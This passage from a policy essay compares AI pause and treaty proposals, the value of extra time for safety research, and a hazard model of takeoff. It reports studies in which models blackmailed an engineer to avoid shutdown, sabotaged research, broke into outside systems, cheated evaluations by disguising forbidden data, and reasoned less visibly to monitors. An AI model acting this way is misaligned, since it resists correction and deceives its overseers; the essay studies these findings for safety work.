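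But that formula assumes the secret project finds its own methods, whereas under Plan A it could read everyone else's. If published methods improved threefold a year, the hidden chips would be as useful for training after four years as the country's whole stock was at the start. That wouldn't be enough for superintelligence by itself, but it would make the estimate of a decade look optimistic. The plan's safety margin therefore depends on slow algorithmic progress, and its publication rule lets anyone who cheats use the progress that others make.

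### What sets the length of a halt

A halt by some developers lasts only until another developer catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate how long that would take for different groups of countries.

| Who stops | Who catches up | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | A Chinese company | About six months |
| The United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere | A developer in another country | Probably a couple of years |
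| The United States and China, with worldwide enforcement | A secret project | Possibly decades |

The AI Futures Project estimates that an American halt would gain about a year rather than six months. It also expects an international agreement to gain years and potentially decades. Once the two leading countries have stopped and can keep chips away from everyone else, no company is close enough behind to force the halt to end early.

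Scher and colleagues would keep their treaty in force until conditions are safe. They suggest requiring a years-long record of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods will work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They recognize that the treaty might fail before then.

Plan A has a target date because the AI Futures Project doubts that such a deal can last. *Introducing Plan A* cites past arms control agreements. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine strained them and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. While a halt is in force, hidden projects keep working, and better chips and methods gradually make it possible to build dangerous AI on university equipment. Neither side could then be sure that the other wasn't cheating. The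 draft treaty's research ban is meant to postpone that point, but a ban strict enough to do so may be harder for governments to keep.

### Why an international halt takes longest to arrange

The US government could stop its own companies' research with little preparation, but an international halt needs the consent of at least one other government. The AI Futures Project expects even choosing auditors to be harder, because the US and China would have to agree on who may inspect their most valuable data centres. China might agree to a halt if it also fears losing control of AI and expects to lose the race, since a tie would then be an improvement.

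Much of the equipment for checking compliance doesn't exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* says the equipment would take one to two years to get ready. But Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. If full automation of AI research comes in 2027, as the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast in November, equipment that takes two years to get ready could arrive after it was most needed.

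Governments could act sooner with cruder measures. The project suggests that if a deal came before the equipment was ready, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. Inspectors can check that a data centre is off more easily than they can check what it is computing. But a shutdown would cut off customers and safety researchers, so governments would face pressure to end it quickly.

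Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with measures that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible. Arms control has usually developed this way, and it doesn't require governments to accept the whole treaty at once. But Scher and colleagues warn that waiting makes the treaty harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world and governments may start building secret facilities.

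Diplomacy had only begun by December 2026. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help after an accident, but it doesn't limit research. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global agreement on AI safety.

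### What happens when the deal ends

A one-year cap on training leaves an overhang of unused computing power, and a much longer international agreement can leave a far larger one. The AI Futures Project compares this unused computing power to dry tinder.

Suppose companies used 66% of their chips for capability research before a deal, and the deal allows only 5%. While it lasts, the world's stock of chips grows eightfold. (That would take six years if the stock doubled every two years, which is much slower than it grows today.) When the deal collapses, companies return to 66%, which gives them 13 times as many chips for capability research as the day before, and eight times as many as before the deal. Progress could at first be 13 times as fast as under the deal, so companies would make as much progress in about a month as they made in a year under the deal.

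If the deal collapsed after six years, dangerous capabilities would still arrive years later than without it, but takeoff could be much shorter. By the same formula as before, eight times as many chips make progress about four times as fast once companies have adjusted. A takeoff that would have lasted 18 months with the original chips would last about four months. Researchers would have gained years before takeoff but lost more than a year of takeoff itself, when they could have studied the most relevant systems.

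The draft treaty's research ban would limit the stock of unused methods, but the chips would remain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty could therefore move quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the plants that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and hope that strong verification and enforcement would be enough.

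A collapse late in Plan A would start from a more dangerous position than a collapse of the draft treaty. Both countries would have AI near the level of top human experts, and everyone would know the latest published methods. Companies could immediately use these systems for AI research, whereas if the draft treaty collapsed, they would have models from before the halt.

### Mutually assured destruction of computing power

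Plan A aims to stop anyone from keeping the chips that accumulate during the deal. Each country could destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal began, for example with a kill switch inside the other's data centres. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's new chips, but would expect to lose its own new chips in return. This borrows from nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

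In the example, the destruction would leave an eighth of the chips. Even if companies then put 66% of those into capability research, that research would have only about 1.7 times as many chips as under the deal, instead of 13 times as many. Some of the old chips would also have worn out by then. If the switches worked, they would remove most of the hardware overhang.

An international halt wouldn't remove existing knowledge. Published methods would remain public, and a government could copy a model's weights before the data centre shut down. Companies would restart with about as many chips as they had at the beginning but with much better models and methods, so takeoff could still be faster than without the deal.

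The threat might also deter one country more than the other. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If the two countries shared new chips more equally during the deal, destroying those chips would restore the American advantage. China would then have more to lose from a collapse, and an American government tired of the deal might find a collapse acceptable. A Chinese government that foresaw this might not sign.

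Hidden chips would matter more once the new chips were destroyed. In the example, a country hides 1.5% of its original chips. These would make up only about 0.2% of its stock on the last day of the deal, but 1.5% again after the destruction. If the two countries also destroyed the old chips they knew about, a country with a hidden data centre could be the only one with a large amount of computing power.

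A kill switch would also be dangerous. In Plan A, AI does most office work by the 2030s, so destroying the chips would wreck both economies. That gives each government a strong reason to keep the deal, but it also makes a threat to destroy the chips over a small violation hard to believe. A false alarm or a hacker could do the same damage. If one government suspected the other of secretly disabling the switches in its own data centres, it would have a reason to trigger them while some still worked.

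Deterrence doesn't settle ordinary disagreements either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how to watch and threaten the other side but has almost nothing on how the two countries would make decisions. They would have to agree, for example, on when to raise the ceiling and whether a suspicious experiment broke the rules. Friedman argues that each government would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes, and that verification can't give it a reason to stay in the deal as leaders and relative power change.

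### Is a short slowdown enough?

On November 30, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, in a post quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he opposed a pause by Anthropic or the American industry alone but supported a global, verifiable pause that included China. He thinks the chances of getting one are "very low" and the chances of keeping it for long are even lower, but he wrote that "we should try".

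This brings him closer to the AI Futures Project than his essay did. Before the post appeared, Lifland had named Plan A and the draft treaty as examples of the kind of deal the United States should seek. He and the project still disagree about what to do without a deal, and about how much danger would be left.

How much an extra year buys depends largely on how hard alignment is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough. They point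 out that early AI systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

A short slowdown could greatly reduce the risk and still leave a lot of it. In an August example that it called highly uncertain, the AI Futures Project put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% in a full-speed takeoff and around 40% with good domestic regulation that kept the United States ahead of China. So Amodei could be right that a year or two would be valuable, and Lifland could be right that it wouldn't make the risk very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good practices can make AI safe. The project's percentages are also judgments, and no experiment on today's models can show how long it will take to align a much more capable one.

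The two sides disagree less about the size of the American lead, which both put at a year or less. Amodei hopes to lengthen it with export controls, better security and measures against distillation. He also expects China to slow its own development somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control. The earlier calculation put China's lag at 10 to 17 months without distillation or rented chips. If that is right, Amodei's measures could provide the year or two he wants, but not the many years Lifland thinks are necessary.

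Amodei is more doubtful that anyone could enforce a long pause. He expects regulation in democracies and a few negotiated limits, such as a ban on the worst military uses of AI. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project and Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about enforcement because advanced chips are scarce and large data centres are hard to hide. Their case is good for the first few years but weaker for later decades, when dangerous AI may need far fewer chips.

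They also disagree about who should move first. Lifland would pause American research before negotiating, whereas Amodei would not pause until China did. Pausing first could make an American offer more believable, but it would also give China a reason to delay, since its companies would catch up during the talks. If China needs a year to catch up and the equipment for checking a deal takes one to two years to build, the American lead could run out before the full system was ready. Lifland's plan therefore probably needs a cruder deal within the first year, such as an agreement to switch off the largest data centres, or the United States would have to resume research to stay ahead.

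## What safety researchers could do with the time

How much a delay helps safety researchers depends on what limits their work, whether they need a year or two, as Amodei hopes, or many years, as Lifland expects. They need capable models to study, computing power, skilled colleagues and, increasingly, help from AI systems. Some experiments also take a long time however many people and chips are available. Each kind of delay eases only some of these limits, and a chip shortage makes some of them worse.

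### Is time worth much without capable models?

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make alignment research worse. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause at GPT-4's level would have left researchers testing ideas on models that Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

Belrose treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks that little of this work helped and that some of it misled people. Training on human feedback, by contrast, became useful because researchers could try it on large language models.

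Amodei reached a similar conclusion about 2023 in his September 2026 essay, where he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and now wants to slow down so that researchers can study them.

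But other work besides alignment research also takes time. Companies can secure their computers, and governments can write laws, without a more capable model. Under Project Glasswing, better AI found flaws faster than people could repair them. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a global pause, ideally lasting decades, during which people could work on alignment or on raising human intelligence. Amodei says more time for public deliberation is good, and that was presumably also true in 2023.

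People made little use of the time they had. They could have started building the equipment for checking an international agreement without a pause, yet much of it still didn't exist more than three years after the 2023 open letter. Governments and companies seem to prepare when a danger looks close, so an extra year in 2023 would probably have produced less security and legislation than an extra year now, as well as less alignment research.

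It is harder to judge how much theoretical research would gain from a pause. Theory produced poor results before 2020, but the field was small then and had almost nothing to test its ideas on. In a pause that began today, theorists could still test their ideas on today's models.

### What older models can still teach

If a pause froze AI at its present level, safety researchers might eventually run out of things to learn from it. Recent work at Anthropic suggests this wouldn't happen quickly.

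In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. Some blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were no longer Anthropic's best models by the time the results came out in May 2026. Using older models helped because Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail scenario, so neither could recognize the test.

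The main experiments gave Sonnet 4 extra training and then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime when given the chance.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
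| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of situations similar to the test, with a twenty-eighth of the text. The advice also looked much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only advised. The model therefore seems to have learned something more general than how to pass. It also did better on a broader automated assessment, whereas training on imitations of the test hardly improved behaviour elsewhere.

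In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs acting well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This work partly supports Belrose and Amodei. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, which was enough until models began using tools to act on their own. Researchers who had only the chatbots of 2023 would probably not have discovered that this training was insufficient. But once researchers had a model that misbehaved, they could keep learning from it even after better models replaced it.

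The work also gives a rough idea of how long such research takes. Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic noticed the problem, came out in May 2025. Opus 4.5, the first production model trained with the new methods, followed in November. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in OpenAI's July incident could be capable enough to take over the entire internet. If he is right, and the next problem also takes six months to fix, researchers may have time to fix only one. A one-year delay would give them time to fix two more, but a delay of a few days wouldn't be long enough to fix another.

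### Whether the lessons carry over

Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods will work in much stronger models. Anthropic has used them in every production model since Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in these particular tests. However, Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

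Some of the training in the table carried over to other situations and some didn't. Anthropic could tell which was which only because it had a separate assessment for comparison. Such assessments can also fail. In September, Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

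The most serious alignment problems may not have appeared yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. If that worry is justified, researchers could spend a long pause at a low capability level perfecting solutions to the wrong problems.

More capable models can also be harder to study. Researchers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A delay at the present level of capability would keep this method useful for longer and give researchers more time to develop ways to examine a model's internal activity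 directly instead.

What researchers attempt also depends on whether they can count on the time. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates more on research that should help within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Lindsey attributes the shift largely to present needs, such as investigating misbehaviour, so extra time might not reverse it. But a guaranteed five years would make long projects less risky, whereas five one-year delays, each possibly the last, would encourage researchers to keep choosing projects that produce results within months.

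### AI systems as safety researchers

Safety researchers can study a capable model or use it as an assistant, and these uses don't require the same level of capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct alignment failures in much weaker open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

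Chen and colleagues assigned five agents to each of ten known problems, including deception, flattery and made-up facts. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each test took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks, but the researchers kept another hidden to check whether the improvements were real.

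The best methods improved the hidden score for all ten problems and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. But the agents are cheap enough to make that many attempts. Running five of them for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs at most $960, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

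The results are less encouraging about choosing what to work on. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that humans still play a pivotal role when AI agents create new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is consistent with human ideas not helping Chen and colleagues' agents, because humans had already chosen the problems and benchmarks.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment more directly by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A human expert would score an estimated 77%. The benchmark measures only agreement with the experts, who could be wrong about which project would turn out better.

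AI assistants also create work, because someone has to check them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise forbidden training data. The monitors caught them, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. More capable agents trying to avoid detection could be harder to catch. Without a trusted benchmark, reviewers may also mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

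### How much more a later month is worth

If AI assistants keep improving, a month of safety research next year should produce more than a month now. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much more. It measures how well models design experiments and interpret the results when a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Models and 24 human experts worked on the same eight AI research problems, with up to 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt.

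The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before then. If the trend held for another year and applied to safety research, researchers would need a sixteenth of the chip time to get the same result, so by this measure a month next December would be worth 16 months now.

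The same experiments also support a much lower figure. When models could use all 40 hours, the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, or about 1.8× a year, with no sign of acceleration. The efficiency measure tracks how soon a model matches an expert's result and doesn't count any improvement beyond that. Models now reach that point much sooner, but their final results after the full 40 hours are improving more slowly.

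The larger figure is therefore more relevant to problems that experts could solve with enough experiments, such as those Chen and colleagues studied. The smaller figure is a better guide for problems that nobody knows how to solve, and may still be too high. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was entirely new. The human experts didn't invent one either, so 40 hours of chip time may be too little to expect one.

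Safety researchers also often lack a reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Chip time is also only part of the work. If half of a project became 16 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, the whole project would go less than twice as fast.

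AI assistants speed up capability research too. Without a delay, later months also bring more new capabilities for safety researchers to deal with, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because it is harder to get feedback on. A delay is especially useful if it gives safety researchers strong assistants while limiting what capability researchers can do with them. A waiting period that exempts safety work does this directly. A complete stop keeps everyone's assistants from improving, so safety researchers get no better help in its later months than in its first.

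The pace after a delay matters too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines a plan in which each generation of AI helps humans align the next one and estimate the chance that it is scheming, or secretly working against them. The plan requires that the first generation isn't scheming, and the hope is that keeping the steps between generations small will let each one help align the next.

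Chen and colleagues tried one such step. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If a pause ended in a jump equal to a year of progress, the old models would have to help align a model much further ahead of them.

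### What more chips and more people can't replace

More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but researchers also need time to learn from one experiment before they design the next. Chen and colleagues' five agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each test was short. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. If each test for such failures took three days, five agents would need about three months to run 150. Researchers with 150 agents could run all the tests in three days, but they couldn't use the results of one to improve another. In a single run on flattery, keeping the agents from reading one another's results reduced the improvement by about a quarter.

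Better predictions could save some of this time, since researchers don't need to run an experiment if they know how it will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they won't close 90% of it until October 2030. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, predictions that good would come too late to make up for the missing time.

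Safety tests on small models need few chips, so a chip shortage mainly limits large experiments. The AI Futures Project points out that companies also need computing power to monitor their AI systems as they work. A limit on capability research that exempts safety work can free chips for both large safety experiments and monitoring. Under the project's proposal, companies could also donate computing power to outside safety groups.

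A shortage of skilled people takes longer to fix. The researchers in Chen and colleagues' comparison had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. A six-week delay is too short to give anyone that much experience, although a company can move experienced staff from other teams, as Anthropic did. Stopping capability research would free many more people who already know how to train and test models. Nobody could make them work on safety, and some would prefer to build products. A chip shortage wouldn't free these people, because their employers would still want better models.

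An international research ban could also hinder safety work. Belrose argued that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, and feared that safety researchers would need government approval for their experiments. Training on human feedback, for example, made models better behaved but also much more useful. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have to decide whether to allow a new method like this.

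Export controls do nothing for safety research at the leading American companies unless those companies use the larger lead to slow down.

The table compares how the main kinds of delay affect researchers at the leading companies. The last column shows how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, which is the extra time available for experiments that can't be sped up.

| Delay | Models to study | Chips for safety work | Skilled people | Help from AI | Extra time |
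|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Existing models | More if the company moves them | More if the company moves staff | Much the same | A few days |
| Delayed release only | New models for staff, not outsiders | More if the company moves them from customers | Much the same | New models for staff, not outsiders | Little or none |
| Waiting period of 14 to 90 days | New models before capability teams use them | Much the same | Much the same | Newest models if safety work is exempt | Weeks to months, mostly late in takeoff |
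| Worldwide chip shortage | New models, arriving more slowly | Fewer | Much the same | Less, because AI assistants need chips | Months to years, depending on its length |
| Export controls | No change | No change | No change | No change | None unless the leader slows |
| Cap on training runs | Models within the cap, which improve with better methods | More, though capability experiments compete for them | Much the same | Improves with better methods | Months to years |
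| US stop on capability research | Existing models | More if safety work is exempt | More if they switch to safety | Stays at the same level | About a year |
| 15% limit on chips for capability research | New models, arriving more slowly | More if companies don't give them all to customers | More if they switch to safety | Improves slowly | About a year |
| Draft treaty | Existing models | More if governments allow the work | More, within the research ban | Stays at about the same level | Years, possibly decades |
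| Plan A | Models up to the level of top human experts | More if governments reserve them | More if they switch to safety | Improves up to the ceiling | About ten years |

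## The same year under different rules in one model

A year in which safety researchers have better models, more chips and more colleagues should be safer than a year without them, but it is hard to say by how much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, compares six rules by putting them into the same model and giving each the same amount of time. Most of the rules come from the AI Futures Project's August proposals.

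The model simulates one company during takeoff, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The company's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. It normally uses 50% of that power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research. Better AI models also speed it up, by a factor of ten between Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI.

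Five of the rules use a year of lead. Under each of them, the company reaches some level of capability 12 months later than it would have at full speed, and no level is delayed by more than that. The figure comes from the estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

### Danger from running a model and danger from improving it

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, roughly the chance that it happens in a given month, is:

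hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

The state hazard, h, is the monthly danger of running a model at the current level of capability. The step hazard, k, is the danger of each unit of capability gained, when the company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Multiplying k by the pace of progress gives a monthly figure. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both dangers by the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

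The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. It matters for any delay because slowing down does not by itself reduce either danger. Suppose that running models between two levels of capability carries a hazard of 0.02 a month, and that the step between the levels adds 0.03 in total. A company that crosses in one month accumulates a total hazard of 0.05. A company that takes three months accumulates 0.09, because it runs dangerous models for longer and still takes the same step. The slower company is safer only if its safety research cuts the hazard by more than 44% on average.

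Hazards add up over time. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability means H = 1.39. At full speed, three quarters of that total comes from the last three months of takeoff, when the company covers the upper half of the capability range.

### Where the 8.3% comes from

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan inferred this figure, which nobody has measured, by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimates of a 75% risk in a full-speed takeoff and about 40% under a well-run cap on assessed risk.

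The calculation treats that cap as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which the company's computing power doesn't grow. A 40% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. The pause itself adds only 0.02, because the first model isn't very dangerous. The year's safety knowledge therefore has to reduce the remaining hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, which takes a reduction of 8.3% each month.

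If the AI Futures Project had guessed that the lower risk was 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give a rate of 3.6% a month. A guess of 20% would give 14.5%. The model's results therefore follow from the project's judgments and can't confirm them.

### A year in which safety research achieves nothing

The differences between the rules are easiest to see when safety research produces no knowledge, because each rule can then change the risk only by changing how long the company spends at each level of capability. Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75% for this comparison.

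Compute floors raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, even though the company spends longer at every capability level. Using exactly a year of lead requires cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7%, which lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 30.

A lag on the models the company uses for research raises the risk by 16.8 points. The lag has to be 21 months to use up a year of lead, far more than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested. It slows research most late in takeoff, when the newest models are much better than the old ones, so it keeps the company longest at the levels where running a model is most dangerous.

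A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything during it. The wait itself adds 0.028 to the total hazard. But the company's computing power quadruples during the pause, so it resumes with twice the research speed and finishes takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. Spending less time with dangerous models lowers the total hazard by 0.201.

This saving comes from an overhang, which people usually count as a drawback of pausing. It outweighs the downside of waiting only if the company pauses at a fairly harmless level of AI capability. The two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and a pause that starts in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

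### A year in which it works

Gan also compares the rules in ten versions of the model in which safety research does work. The versions differ in how productive the research is, whether better models make it more productive, how much of the resulting knowledge still applies to stronger models, and whether danger continues after takeoff. The table gives the change in risk from 75%, in percentage points.

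| Rule | Research achieves nothing | Research removes 8.3% a month | Range across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | +5.4 | −58.6 | −70.9 to −15.3 |
| Pause, with freed chips used for safety | −4.9 | −54.8 | −67.8 to −20.8 |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | −3.6 | −12.3 | −16.7 to −6.4 |
| Model lag | +16.8 | −6.8 | −36.0 to +12.1 |
| Cap on monthly risk | – | −10.5 | −73.7 to +24.5 |
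| Safety floor only, no delay | 0 | −29.1 | −43.7 to −7.4 |

(The cap has no first entry because, without safety knowledge, the company's later models would be too dangerous to run under it, and takeoff would never finish.)

In the main scenario, the risk is about 16% with the floors and 68% with the model lag, although both use a year of lead. Most of the difference comes from where the chips go, since the floors raise the share for safety research from 5% to 25% and the lag doesn't change it. Moving chips from customers to safety research without delaying advanced AI lowers the risk by 29 points, over four times as much as the lag does.

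Likewise, a pause helps about four times as much when the idle research chips go to safety as when all the chips serve customers. The second kind of pause is the stop on capability research that the AI Futures Project considers simplest to enforce. It is easy to check, but it achieves much less than the year could.

Unlike the other rules, a cap on monthly risk limits the danger and lets the delay vary. Gan chooses a cap that uses a year of lead in the main scenario, a hazard of about 0.049 a month for all companies together. If safety research is half as productive as expected, the same cap delays the company by up to 25 months. At a quarter of the expected productivity, the delay is 52 months, and the total risk rises by 20 points because the company spends years just under the limit. A government that can accept only a year of delay would have to abandon the cap long before then.

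The lag and the cap do much better when late delay is valuable, for example because safety research benefits from growing computing power. In that case, the lag lowers the risk by 36 points and the cap by 74. But to choose either one for this reason, a government would have to know in advance that late delay was valuable. The floors and the pause for safety research lower the risk in all ten versions, whereas the lag raises it in three.

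### Learning first and developing later

Gan also designs a policy that makes better use of the year. The company spends the first 12 months only on safety research, which produces knowledge about 2.7 times as fast as usual. It then starts the original 18-month AI development schedule a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, capability research now needs an eighth of the chips instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

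In the main scenario, this policy leaves a risk of 2%. It keeps the hazard under the monthly cap as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as in that scenario. At that minimum, the policy's productivity bound, research removes about 5.8% of later hazard a month and the risk is 8%.

No policy can keep both the cap and the one-year limit if productivity is below about 4.8% a month, which is 57% of the main scenario's. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model would have a state hazard about 57 times the cap, so the company has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the main scenario's productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip on safety research, or 17.2 months in total. The company has 30 months, the 18 of a normal takeoff plus the extra year. If research is slower than 17.2/30 of the assumed speed, the halvings take longer than that. Between 57%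 and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any policy can keep both limits.

The 2% and 8% figures depend on a company being able to serve no customers for 30 months and still increase its computing power 32-fold. A company with no sales could hardly pay for that, so a government would have to. In a milder, more believable version with the main scenario's productivity, the company would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers about 39% of its chips. The risk would again be 8%.

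The policy also depends on lessons from early models protecting against much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge is lost between the start and end of takeoff, the policy works only if safety research is slightly more productive than in the main scenario. This dependence is a weakness, because Kutasov and colleagues couldn't show that the lessons from their own training methods carry over to much stronger models.

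### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff. Gan's main scenario favours the opposite. The value of a short pause is:

hazard saved per month = m × A − w

A is the hazard still ahead, m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, and w is the hazard of running the present model while waiting. At the start of takeoff, nearly all the hazard is still ahead and the present model is fairly safe, so a month of research at the usual share saves 0.117. In month 15, halfway up the capability range, it saves about 0.036. From month 15.9 its value is negative, because the present model is already dangerous and little hazard is still ahead.

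Waiting has two advantages that this calculation leaves out. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, so a month of research adds more knowledge if it happens later. Knowledge gained later also has less time to become outdated before the most dangerous models arrive. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause in which freed chips go to safety research, again followed by the original schedule.

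| How safety research behaves | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, all knowledge keeps its value | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity triples, all knowledge keeps its value | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant productivity, half of knowledge is lost | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Productivity triples, half of knowledge is lost | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

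Tripling research productivity isn't enough by itself to justify waiting. Even when knowledge also becomes outdated, waiting for the best month lowers the risk by only three more points. But tripling may be too cautious an assumption. The slower trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, 1.8× a year, would raise productivity only about 2.4-fold over 18 months, but their faster trend, a doubling every three months, would raise it 64-fold and make the case for waiting much stronger.

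Late research, however productive, can't undo risk already taken. By month 15, the company in the main scenario has accumulated a quarter of its total hazard, which means a 29% chance that the catastrophe has already happened. A monthly cap makes it even harder to delay a pause, because at full speed the hazard exceeds Gan's cap in month 13.1. A company that plans to pause later than that will break the rule first.

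Waiting to pause can also fail for political reasons, since a government may change its mind. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and then be less willing to pause when it would help.

### Bostrom's pause before deployment

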